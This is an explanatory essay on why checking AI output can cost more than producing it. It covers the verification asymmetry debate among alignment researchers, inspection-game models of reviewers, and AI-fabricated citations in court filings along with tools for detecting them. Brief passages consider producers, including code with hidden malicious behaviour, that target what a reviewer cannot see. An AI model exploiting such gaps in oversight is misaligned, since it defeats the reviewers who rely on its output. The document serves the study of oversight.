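# When Checking AI Output Costs More Than Producing It: Human Review in Law, Medicine, Code and Science

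## Why checking can cost more than producing, and when a reviewer stops checking

In human review, a qualified person examines a piece of work before other people rely on it. A senior lawyer reads a junior's brief before it goes to the court, a doctor reads a draft reply before it goes to a patient, and a few scientists read a manuscript before a journal prints it. These arrangements developed when work took far longer to produce than to read, which kept the volume low enough for reviewers to manage.

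Generative AI has removed that constraint. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper, all for under $15. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that AI can write thousands of lines of code in minutes. People try to review the code line by line, and often it ships anyway.

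The *generation cost* of an output, such as a brief, a code change or a paper, is the money and time needed to produce it. Its *verification cost* is the money and time needed to find out whether it is right. *Review failure* occurs when the rules still require a human check but reviewers no longer examine enough to catch the errors the check is meant to catch. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Another is a reviewer's calculation that the check is not worth its cost. These causes need different remedies, because training may help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much but will do little for one who has correctly concluded that checking is not worth its cost.

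### Why a sudoku is easy to check and a brief is not

A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check, because the checker just has to confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits one to nine once each. Computer scientists say a problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of them believe that some problems in NP have no comparably fast way of finding a solution, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference.

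The sudoku checker has a complete set of rules and can see everything they apply to on the page, but the reader of a legal brief has neither. Looking up whether a cited case exists may take a minute, but finding out whether it supports the sentence that cites it means reading the case. To find out whether the brief omits a decision that goes the other way, the reader has to search beyond the brief, because rereading it won't show what is missing. With a diagnosis, the doctor may also have to sign before the evidence that would confirm it exists, such as a biopsy result or the course of the illness over the next year.

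Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), compares how long tasks take to check with how long they take to do. A Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers or someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as doing the work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in one sentence but would take years of trials to test. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, observe that the length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A short answer may contain an easily missed assumption that needs days of investigation, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to assess. They add that an expert may judge in minutes a claim that takes a novice days.

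Checking can also become easier if someone prepares for it in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Both take effort to create once, then make every later check nearly effortless. Nobody can write an answer key in advance for a brief or a diagnosis, though a database of real cases makes part of the checking easier.

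### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

AI researchers have argued about this because anyone who hopes to hand work to AI systems needs a way to judge the results. Wei argues in his "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Conditions are favorable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check tracks real quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Legal argument and medical judgment meet few of these conditions, so the work that most needs a human reviewer is also the work on which training has the weakest signal to correct errors.

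In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), made the broader claim that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. He argued that comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and that employers could not function if judging a job took as long as doing it. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to produce and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. If committees accept about a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on roughly 62% of them, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't establish correctness,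 because two committees can overlook the same mistake.

Leike himself listed three exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Where buyers cannot test products, as with nutritional supplements, the market fills with low-quality ones. And if a reviewer may not run a piece of code because they suspect hidden malicious behavior, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

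John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the general claim that checking is easier than producing rests on a selection effect. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the ease of checking them is little evidence about problems outside NP. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Critics replied that a reviewer can send back an incomprehensible program and ask for a plainer one, and that in everyday life investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every flaw. A producer trying to get something past the reviewer will also target what the reviewer cannot see. In *My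 AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he still gives some real probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, but he does not expect it to usually work.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "checking" to mean both confirming a reported bug, which is usually easy, and establishing that no bugs remain, which can be very hard. Professional review is mostly the second kind, because a reviewer who approves a document vouches for all of it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes questions with exactly one right answer from those with many acceptable answers. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check another answer by comparing the two, so checking cannot be much harder than producing. If there are many, checking can be harder, because the producer can pick an easy answer while the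 checker must judge whatever is submitted, including borderline cases. Checking can still be easy if a simple rule identifies every acceptable answer, as dividing by two does for the infinitely many odd numbers. Legal briefs and patient messages have many acceptable versions and no such rule.

In some experiments, AI models were better at checking than producing, but in others they were not. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then graded their own steps, which human annotators had also graded for comparison. Each model consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier, because a grader that marked every step "correct" would score exactly the share written correctly, and the comparison doesn't measure the effort each task took. For factual questions, *The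 Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier test that found no advantage for checking with one family of models, and attributes this to how well the models already knew those facts. It also cites work by West and colleagues in which models were better at generating than verifying. Leike himself reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and had not made much progress.

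Wentworth seems to be right about the general argument, and Leike about many particular ones. In human review, the cost of checking relative to producing therefore depends on the task, the reviewer and the kind of assurance the check must give, and can't be derived from a general principle.

### When a check pays for the person who makes it

Even a cheap check may not happen. A reviewer who weighs the matter will check an output when

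**error rate × detection rate × stake > verification cost**

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters. The detection rate is the share of those errors the reviewer finds when checking. The stake is what the reviewer personally gains by catching an error or loses by missing it.

If a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the reviewer $500, the value of checking depends on how often errors occur. When one output in ten contains an error, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $500 = $40, four times its cost. If the tool improves and only one output in fifty is wrong, the same check saves an average of $8, so the reviewer loses $2 by making it, even though each error is as serious as before. The break-even error rate is $10 ÷ (0.80 × $500), or 2.5%. If each missed error cost the reviewer $5,000, a check at the 2% rate would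 save an average of $80 and still be well worth making.

Reviewers can also check less thoroughly. Suppose that a skim costs $1 and finds 20% of errors. At the 10% error rate, a full check nets $30 and a skim nets $9, so the reviewer reads in full. At 2%, a full check loses $2 and a skim nets $1, so the reviewer skims and finds one error in five instead of four. Review probably fails this way more often than through outright skipping, and the failure is hard to see from outside because the reviewer still opens and signs every output.

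When outputs are easier to generate, there are also more of them to check. An office that handles 100 outputs at a 10% error rate receives 10 errors, and checking every output lets 2 of them through. If the office moves to 2,000 outputs at a 2% error rate, it receives 40 errors. At ten minutes per output, checking them all takes 333 hours, more than eight weeks of one person's full-time work. That checking costs $20,000 and catches 32 errors, which is worth $16,000 to a reviewer with a $500 stake in each. If the reviewer stops checking, all 40 errors get through, twenty times as many as before, even though the tool's error rate is a fifth of what it was.

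The condition assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, but a reviewer who has stopped checking has also stopped learning how often the machine is wrong. Automation bias can lower the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, or make the check less careful so that the detection rate falls. Feng and Liu cite research by Lee and See on trust in automation, in which too much trust leads people to accept errors uncritically and too little leads them to abandon the tool. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which greater confidence in generative AI was associated with less self-reported effort at critical thinking. This is consistent with automation bias, but self-reports are not enough to distinguish it from a reasonable decision to check good tools less. The condition also leaves out false alarms, in which the reviewer flags correct output as wrong, and these add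 to the work of checking.

### The inspection game

So far the error rate has been treated as unaffected by checking. Often, though, the person responsible for the output can choose how careful to be and has some idea how often it is checked. Game theorists have studied this situation since the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modeled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons off an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, when the other side may tamper with the items to avoid detection. The political scientist George Tsebelis applied a simple version to crime and policing in 1989 and stated its conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

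In the review version of the game, a producer chooses between careful work, which contains no errors, and careless work, which always contains one. Carelessness saves the producer $20, but getting caught means a $100 fine. The reviewer still faces the $10 check, the 80% detection rate and the $500 stake. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If producers always take care, checking only loses money, so reviewers stop, and producers then have no reason to take care. If every producer is careless, every check is worth the money, but once reviewers check everything, careful work is again the better choice for producers.

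The equilibrium is "mixed": each side varies its behavior at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent. Reviewers are indifferent when the rate of careless work × 0.80 × $500 equals $10, so carelessness settles at cost ÷ (detection rate × stake), here 2.5%. Producers are indifferent when the rate of checking × 0.80 × $100 equals $20, so reviewers check 25% of the work. Doubling the fine to $200 cuts the rate of checking to 12.5% but leaves carelessness at 2.5%, because the fine doesn't affect the reviewer's payoff. Carelessness falls if checks become cheaper, the detection rate improves or the reviewer's stake grows; doubling the stake would halve carelessness to 1.25%. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that this logic could explain why many field studies don't find less crime where punishments are heavier.

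Critics have attacked the assumptions behind this result one by one. Tsebelis assumed that both sides move at the same time, so the inspector cannot commit to a policy in advance. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) recounts Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection that police often can commit, and that penalties then matter again. In the example, an office that commits to checking slightly more than 25% of outputs makes care the better choice for every producer, and doubling the fine lets it achieve this with half the checks. The commitment is hard to keep because the office must continue checking even though each check loses $10 once everyone takes care.

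Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected to the all-or-nothing choices. When both sides can adjust their effort by degrees, penalties affect behavior. In his own analysis, Franckx keeps the discrete choices and finds that small changes in fines don't affect the rates of violation, while large ones can shift the game to a different equilibrium. He also finds that if an inspection costs more than catching even the worst violation is worth to the inspector, the inspector never inspects and the other party spends nothing on compliance. With the $10 check, a reviewer would not check at any stake below $12.50, even if every output were wrong.

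Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, raise a different objection, that the payoffs of the two sides are linked. In their tax example, the revenue agency keeps what it recovers, and the rate of evasion is the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the tax due and the fine, so a heavier fine reduces evasion. This is consistent with Tsebelis's algebra, because a fine that the inspector collects is part of the inspector's stake. In the design of review, a penalty on careless producers can likewise reduce carelessness if some of the penalty goes to the person who finds the error.

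Luciano Andreozzi has argued against larger rewards for inspectors. Chiarini and Marzano mention his variant of the inspection game, in which the inspector moves first, and his 2004 article is titled "Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime". An inspector who sets the policy and earns money from each catch has a reason to let some violations continue. Ishikawa (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, drops the assumption that players calculate perfectly and lets strategies spread through small populations partly by chance. In this model, light and heavy penalties both suppress crime, while intermediate ones carry the greatest risk.

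Laboratory evidence also suggests that the strict version, in which penalties on producers have no effect, is too strong. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments and concludes that punishment deters because people do not reason about each other as far as the equilibrium requires. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred violations, though in a version of the game where theory already predicts it. The weaker claim, that reviewers respond to their own incentives and check less when they expect careful work, does not need the full equilibrium and is the better guide to practice.

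The game changes when AI produces the work. When human producers grow careless because nobody checks, their error rate rises until checking is worthwhile again. A model's error rate does not depend on whether anyone checks a particular brief. If it stays at 2%, below the 2.5% break-even point, the reviewer has no reason to resume checking. The game still applies to the person who passes the model's output along, who may or may not read it first.

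### From one reviewer to a whole economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask what happens when the costs of producing and checking diverge across all kinds of work. They place every task on a line and plot the cost to automate it and the cost to verify it. In their simplified version, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, a term that includes accumulated knowledge, so this cost falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is the expert's wage times the feedback latency, divided by the expert's stock of experience. Feedback latency is the time until the truth comes out, which is milliseconds for a program that will not compile and years for a venture capital investment. A long wait makes checking expensive even if the reading is short, because whoever approved the work remains answerable for it throughout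 the wait.

Each curve has a cut-off. AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than a human's wage. A human check is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay for the check. This budget plays the same role as the left-hand side of the reviewer's condition. The two cut-offs divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
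|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to verify. Suppose AI is the cheaper producer for 70% of tasks, humans can afford to verify 50%, and 40% meet both conditions. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the Runaway Risk Zone, the tasks that AI can do cheaply and humans cannot afford to verify, holds 30% of all tasks. The figures differ because the 50% that humans can afford to verify includes 10% that AI cannot yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the difference and treat the zone as the real source of danger.

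The three economists expect the gap to widen because computing power can grow without a fixed limit, while experience takes years of practice. When AI takes over routine work, juniors lose the practice that would have made them competent reviewers, which the economists call the "missing junior loop". The corrections and annotations that experts make while reviewing also become training data, which makes further automation cheaper.

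A firm can still rationally deploy unchecked output, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Using the earlier figures, at a 2% error rate, skipping a $10 check saves a firm with a $500 stake a net $2. If each error also costs outsiders $5,000, skipping the check costs them $80 on average. Competition adds to the pressure to skip it, since a rival that does so can charge less. Catalini and colleagues therefore favor liability rules and insurance that put the loss back on the deployer, which raises the budget for verification and moves tasks out of the risk zone.

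Most of this remains untested. Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of both curves and take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given. The widening gap follows almost directly from letting computing grow without limit while holding human experience down. They also assume that automation reduces human practice and that using AI to check AI carries a large penalty. One part of the argument has some outside support. Murray reports that research cited in the paper found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs, but this does not establish that competent reviewers will be scarce in ten years. The model also has no error rate for each task, so it cannot be used to show that a tool has become good enough to leave unchecked.

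### Three candidate predictors

Based on the theory, three quantities might predict where human review will fail. The simplest is the ratio of the resources needed to check an output to those needed to produce it. This ratio is very high for a paper that costs $15 to generate and takes an expert ten hours to assess. If the ratio is what matters, review should fail wherever AI has made output easier to produce but no easier to check.

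A separate problem arises when load exceeds review capacity. Capacity is the hours of qualified checking available in a given period, and load is the number of outputs times the hours each one needs. The software researcher Martin Monperrus offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". If one reviewer with 40 hours a week receives the 2,000 outputs above in a single week, he or she can read 240 of them and, at an 80% detection rate, will find about 4 of the 40 errors, however conscientious the reviewer. On this account, a bad ratio does no harm if few outputs arrive, but too many outputs will exceed the reviewer's capacity even when the ratio is good.

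Whether a reviewer keeps checking may depend on how much they stand to lose from a missed error, relative to the effort of a check, rather than on how much work they receive. Two offices could receive the same documents in the same numbers and still differ, because a missed error ends the reviewer's career in one and nobody learns who signed in the other. If this explanation is right, reviewers with a lot to lose would keep checking even when errors are rare, and would turn work away rather than sign it unread when they have more than they can check. Reviewers also have less at stake when errors take years to surface or can't be traced to them, so the penalty in a rulebook may be a poor measure of what they expect to lose.

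## Invented citations in court filings

In the United States and other common-law countries, lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions. A brief cites each decision by name, volume and page, and the judge takes for granted that it exists. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing Avianca over an injury on a flight. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases it cited, because ChatGPT had made them up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both of Mata's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote to other lawyers his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

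Three people normally have a chance to catch a false citation. The lawyer who signs the brief is supposed to check its citations, the opposing lawyer reads the brief to answer it, and the judge, usually with the help of law clerks, reads it before ruling. If they all miss the false citation, one side may lose because of a case that doesn't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 11 US cases in the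 database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025, and 668 for 2026 up to July 27. Self-represented litigants accounted for 405 of the 2026 cases, lawyers for 256, and judges for four.

### One minute or fifteen

AI drafts a brief in seconds. Anyone can check in about a minute that a cited case exists, by pasting the citation into a free lookup tool on CourtListener, an archive of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Checking that the case supports the brief takes longer because someone has to read it. A 6,000-word opinion takes about 25 minutes to read in full, and a lawyer who reads only the cited page and the text around it might need ten. A reasonable but rough guess is 15 minutes per citation. At that rate, for a brief with eleven citations, checking that the cases exist takes 11 minutes and checking that they support the brief takes nearly three hours.

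Hicks lists two further mistakes. The brief may cite a real case that has been overturned, which subscribers to a commercial database can look up. It may also concede a point it should have fought, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice.

The quick check can also miss genuine cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeals briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener, the free tool, had no record of 2,854 of them, about one in ten, although most were probably genuine. Anyone who finds nothing there has to search again in a commercial database, where a single query can cost up to $100. Lawyers usually have a subscription, but people representing themselves usually don't, and many of them don't know that AI can invent a case. In Canada, one free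 database covers courts nationwide, so a tribunal there could fairly say that checking takes only "a simple search."

A real case cited for something it does not support is much harder to catch than an invented one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a database search will find such a case, and that a quick skim may even confirm that it deals with a related area of law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, or 42%, involved a real authority miscited in this way.

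Even a lawyer who knows a filing has a problem may avoid the long work of checking it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he had cited. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

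The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that checking cancels out much of what lawyers gain from AI, which he calls the "verification-value paradox." He reasons that because AI output is unreliable and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court, every gain in speed brings a matching duty to verify by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. The estimates above only partly support him. If a brief used to take ten hours, mostly for searching and writing, three hours of checking would leave most of the time saving intact. The saving would largely disappear if most of those ten hours went on reading cases, because the lawyer still has to read them. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for legal research and weaker for tidying prose or arranging facts the lawyer already knows. He also assumes that lawyers do the checking. Those who skip it keep the whole saving, and Liu and colleagues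 list several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for failing to check.

### Better models, more citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether better models would eliminate invented citations. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents, based on real filings that had got people into trouble, to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had at some time been the default for free users. The researchers looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations in the responses and counted a citation as invented if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. They did not count real cases cited for the wrong point, so the results are a lower bound on error.

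The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o invented 1.23% in mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 at the end of 2025. That increase is too large to be due to chance.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that later decisions had cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, that number was as low as 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a judge is less likely to know it, and free databases are less likely to have it.

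Even a low rate of invented citations can affect many documents. Documents in the test averaged about eleven citations each. If errors fell at random, a rate of 1.23% would leave at least one invented case in 13% of such documents, and a rate of 6.57% in 53%. Errors probably cluster, which would make both shares smaller. But a filer who has looked up three citations and found them all real has learned little about the other eight.

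The series ends in late 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that lawyers used for most of 2026. But it shows that progress on this kind of error can reverse even while models improve in other ways.

### What an F1 score of 55% means for the person checking

Liu and colleagues then tried using AI for the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations to nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, quotations with a word or two changed, and misstatements of what the court had decided. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had held and checked each by hand. The checking systems then had to find the errors in 390 of these 1,300 items.

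Their main system is an agent, meaning a model that can search databases and decide what to look up next. It keeps a list of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the list after every search, up to a limit of 30 steps. With GPT-5 as the model, it found 84.4% of the planted errors. This figure, called recall, is the detection rate from the reviewer's condition. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, a figure called precision. The F1 score combines the two:

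F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 55.0%

A reviewer most needs to know whether the tool misses errors or raises false alarms, and the F1 score doesn't show this. Precision and recall give approximate counts of both for every 100 planted errors.

| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84 | 16 | 122 |
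| GPT-5 without the agent's search tools | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 67 | 33 | 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

Someone using the GPT-5 agent would have to check 206 flags to find 84 errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running a newer model, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the study, though a lawyer who fears a sanction might still prefer the GPT-5 agent.

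The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. If the share were 6.57%, as in GPT-5.1's documents, there would be far more correct citations for each wrong one, and so more for the tool to flag by mistake. Assuming that false alarms rise in proportion, about one in eight of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be right, and about two in five of Claude Code's. A reviewer who finds seven false alarms for every real error may well start ignoring the tool's flags.

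Many false alarms came from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the rest from other sources. A few supposed false alarms were real mistakes. The agent found more than ten typing errors that the original authors had missed. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. GPT-5 found only 53% of them, partly because official page numbers are often available only from commercial publishers. It found 83% of misstated holdings. Liu and colleagues caution that planted errors may differ from those in real filings.

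The agent took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt contained only two citations. The agent often ran out of steps before finishing. The longest brief in the collection contains more than 1,000 citations.

Newer tools make this kind of check very cheap, but not yet reliable. American judges often follow a citation with a few words in parentheses that state what the cited case held. Demir used a test that removes those words and asks a model to choose them from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also removed the right answer and let the model reply "none of these." Six general-purpose models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. He compared them with "decision models," which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions with no right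 answer, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

Every model in Demir's comparison cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions, so the main expense is now paying someone to follow up the flags. If Jev's rates held for a brief with eleven correct citations, it would raise about three false alarms. Checking only those would take 45 minutes instead of nearly three hours, but three in ten bad citations would get through. The test is also easier to run than the check a lawyer needs, because the models received only the passage that cites the case, not the case itself.

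### Two invented cases in a dispute over a dog

The California Court of Appeal decided *Torres Campos v. Munoz* in March 2026. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the family dog, Kyra, and the right to visit her. The lawyer for his former domestic partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, refused in a letter that cited two cases that did not exist.

Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing that two of the cases it cited were fabricated. When the dispute reached the family court, she cited the same two cases in a proposed order she drafted for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts. The judge adopted the order. By then the lawyer who introduced the cases, Torres's lawyer (twice) and the court had all failed to catch the fabrications, though two searches of about a minute each would have exposed them.

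Torres appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on nonexistent cases. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains, the appeals court held that he had forfeited the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order. The judges agreed that the family court had erred, but they declined to use their discretion to overlook the forfeiture because that would have excused Torres's lawyer for failing to verify the citations. They also sanctioned Munoz's lawyer.

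The three checks were not independent. A judge who sees both sides treat a case as real has less reason to look it up, and a lawyer has less reason to doubt a case that the other side has put in writing. If the checks had been independent and each had caught 80% of invented cases, only one in 125 would have got past all three. The consequences fell mainly on Torres, who had checked nothing himself and could hardly have been expected to.

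In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal costs, the opposing side did check the citations. The plaintiffs filed their brief on January 22, 2026. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's letter ruling of July 1, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the defendants' reply five days later pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) recommends the ruling to every litigator who uses AI or meets it in an opponent's work. The defendants had to answer the brief anyway, and every false citation they found helped their case. An opponent with something to gain can thus expose an error within days, whereas in *Torres Campos* the errors survived until after the judgment.

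### Paying opponents to check

Courts have begun to give opposing lawyers a financial reason to check for invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also found his appeal frivolous, which might have entitled the other side to its legal fees. The court refused to award them because the other side had not reported the fabrications and seems to have learned of them only from the court.

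The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes *Noland* as the start of a trend. Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The court did not sanction him because he had cited no false cases himself, but it said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases cited against them. A federal appeals court in Chicago and a federal trial court in Mississippi have criticized lawyers for similar lapses.

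Other courts have ordered compensation for the opposing party instead. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the court made the offenders pay the other side's fees. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the court in the Ader case ordered the defendants and their lawyer to cover the costs and fees that their false quotations had caused the plaintiff.

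All of these rulings raise the stakes for the reviewer. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $400 an hour and a missed fabrication puts $20,000 in fees at risk. Looking up eleven citations costs about $73. If that catches 90% of invented cases, it pays for itself when more than about one filing in 245 contains one. Reading all eleven cases costs $1,100, which the fees alone would justify only if more than one filing in 16 contained an error. Refusing fees therefore gives opponents a good reason to look up the citations but much less reason to read the cases. The better incentive for reading them is an older one, the chance to win the argument by finding a misread precedent.

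Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects to sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing someone else's fabrications, calling it "somewhat of a slippery slope." Rule 11, the federal rule on court filings, makes lawyers answerable for the filings they present, and the ethics rule on candor covers their own false statements. A lawyer who failed to notice someone else's fabrication has broken neither rule. Such sanctions may also be unfair, because the innocent side's client will usually pay for the time spent checking.

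UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* takes the opposing view that reviewing an opponent's citations is a professional obligation as well as good strategy. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, adds that representing a client zealously includes reading the cases the other side relies on, and anyone who does will notice when one doesn't exist.

Wilkinson's objection has little force against *Torres Campos*, because Torres's lawyer put the false cases into her own proposed order. It is stronger against *Noland*, where the respondents had filed nothing false and still lost their chance to recover fees for a frivolous appeal. Wilkinson accepts that courts may deny relief to a lawyer they think was not diligent enough, so his objection is to formal sanctions. But the *Noland* approach also lets the offending side avoid paying its opponent's fees. Awarding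 fees to opponents who report a fabrication, as in *Ader*, gives them a reason to check and avoids that problem when the offender can pay, though many people who represent themselves probably can't.

### Have fines slowed the growth?

Liu and colleagues cite a judge who raised the penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." The inspection game suggests one reason, which is that heavier fines on producers may do little if nobody gains by checking. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer in the LeTennier case who filed appeal papers with 23 fake citations, many of them after someone alerted him to the problem, and argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000.

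Most offenders pay nothing. Langham's figures show that American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases (19%) in 2025 and in 58 of 668 cases (9%) in the first seven months of 2026, although she describes a crackdown. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 59 to 21. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still open when she counted, so the final share may be higher. Fines in both years were most often between $1,000 and $5,000. Of fifty decisions from January 2026 that Charlotin lists, about two in five ended in a warning.

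Lawyers' share of the American cases barely changed, from 40% in 2025 to 38% in 2026 up to July. If fines worked, that share should have fallen more, because lawyers also risk their licenses and reputations. This is weak evidence against deterrence, though, because lawyers may have adopted AI faster than the public did, and fines could have kept their share from growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

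The quarterly count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will rise, because the quarter was little more than half over and new decisions take time to reach the database. The 19% drop from the first quarter to the third contradicts the claim by Liu and colleagues that the problem is not correcting itself. Part of their evidence is a chart of cumulative cases, which cannot fall even when there are fewer new cases each quarter.

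Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He also doubts that the problem was ever very large, saying there are not "that many cases, all things considered." Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) likewise described the total, then 719, as tiny relative to the volume of American litigation, but added that invented law is dangerous because of the errors courts don't detect.

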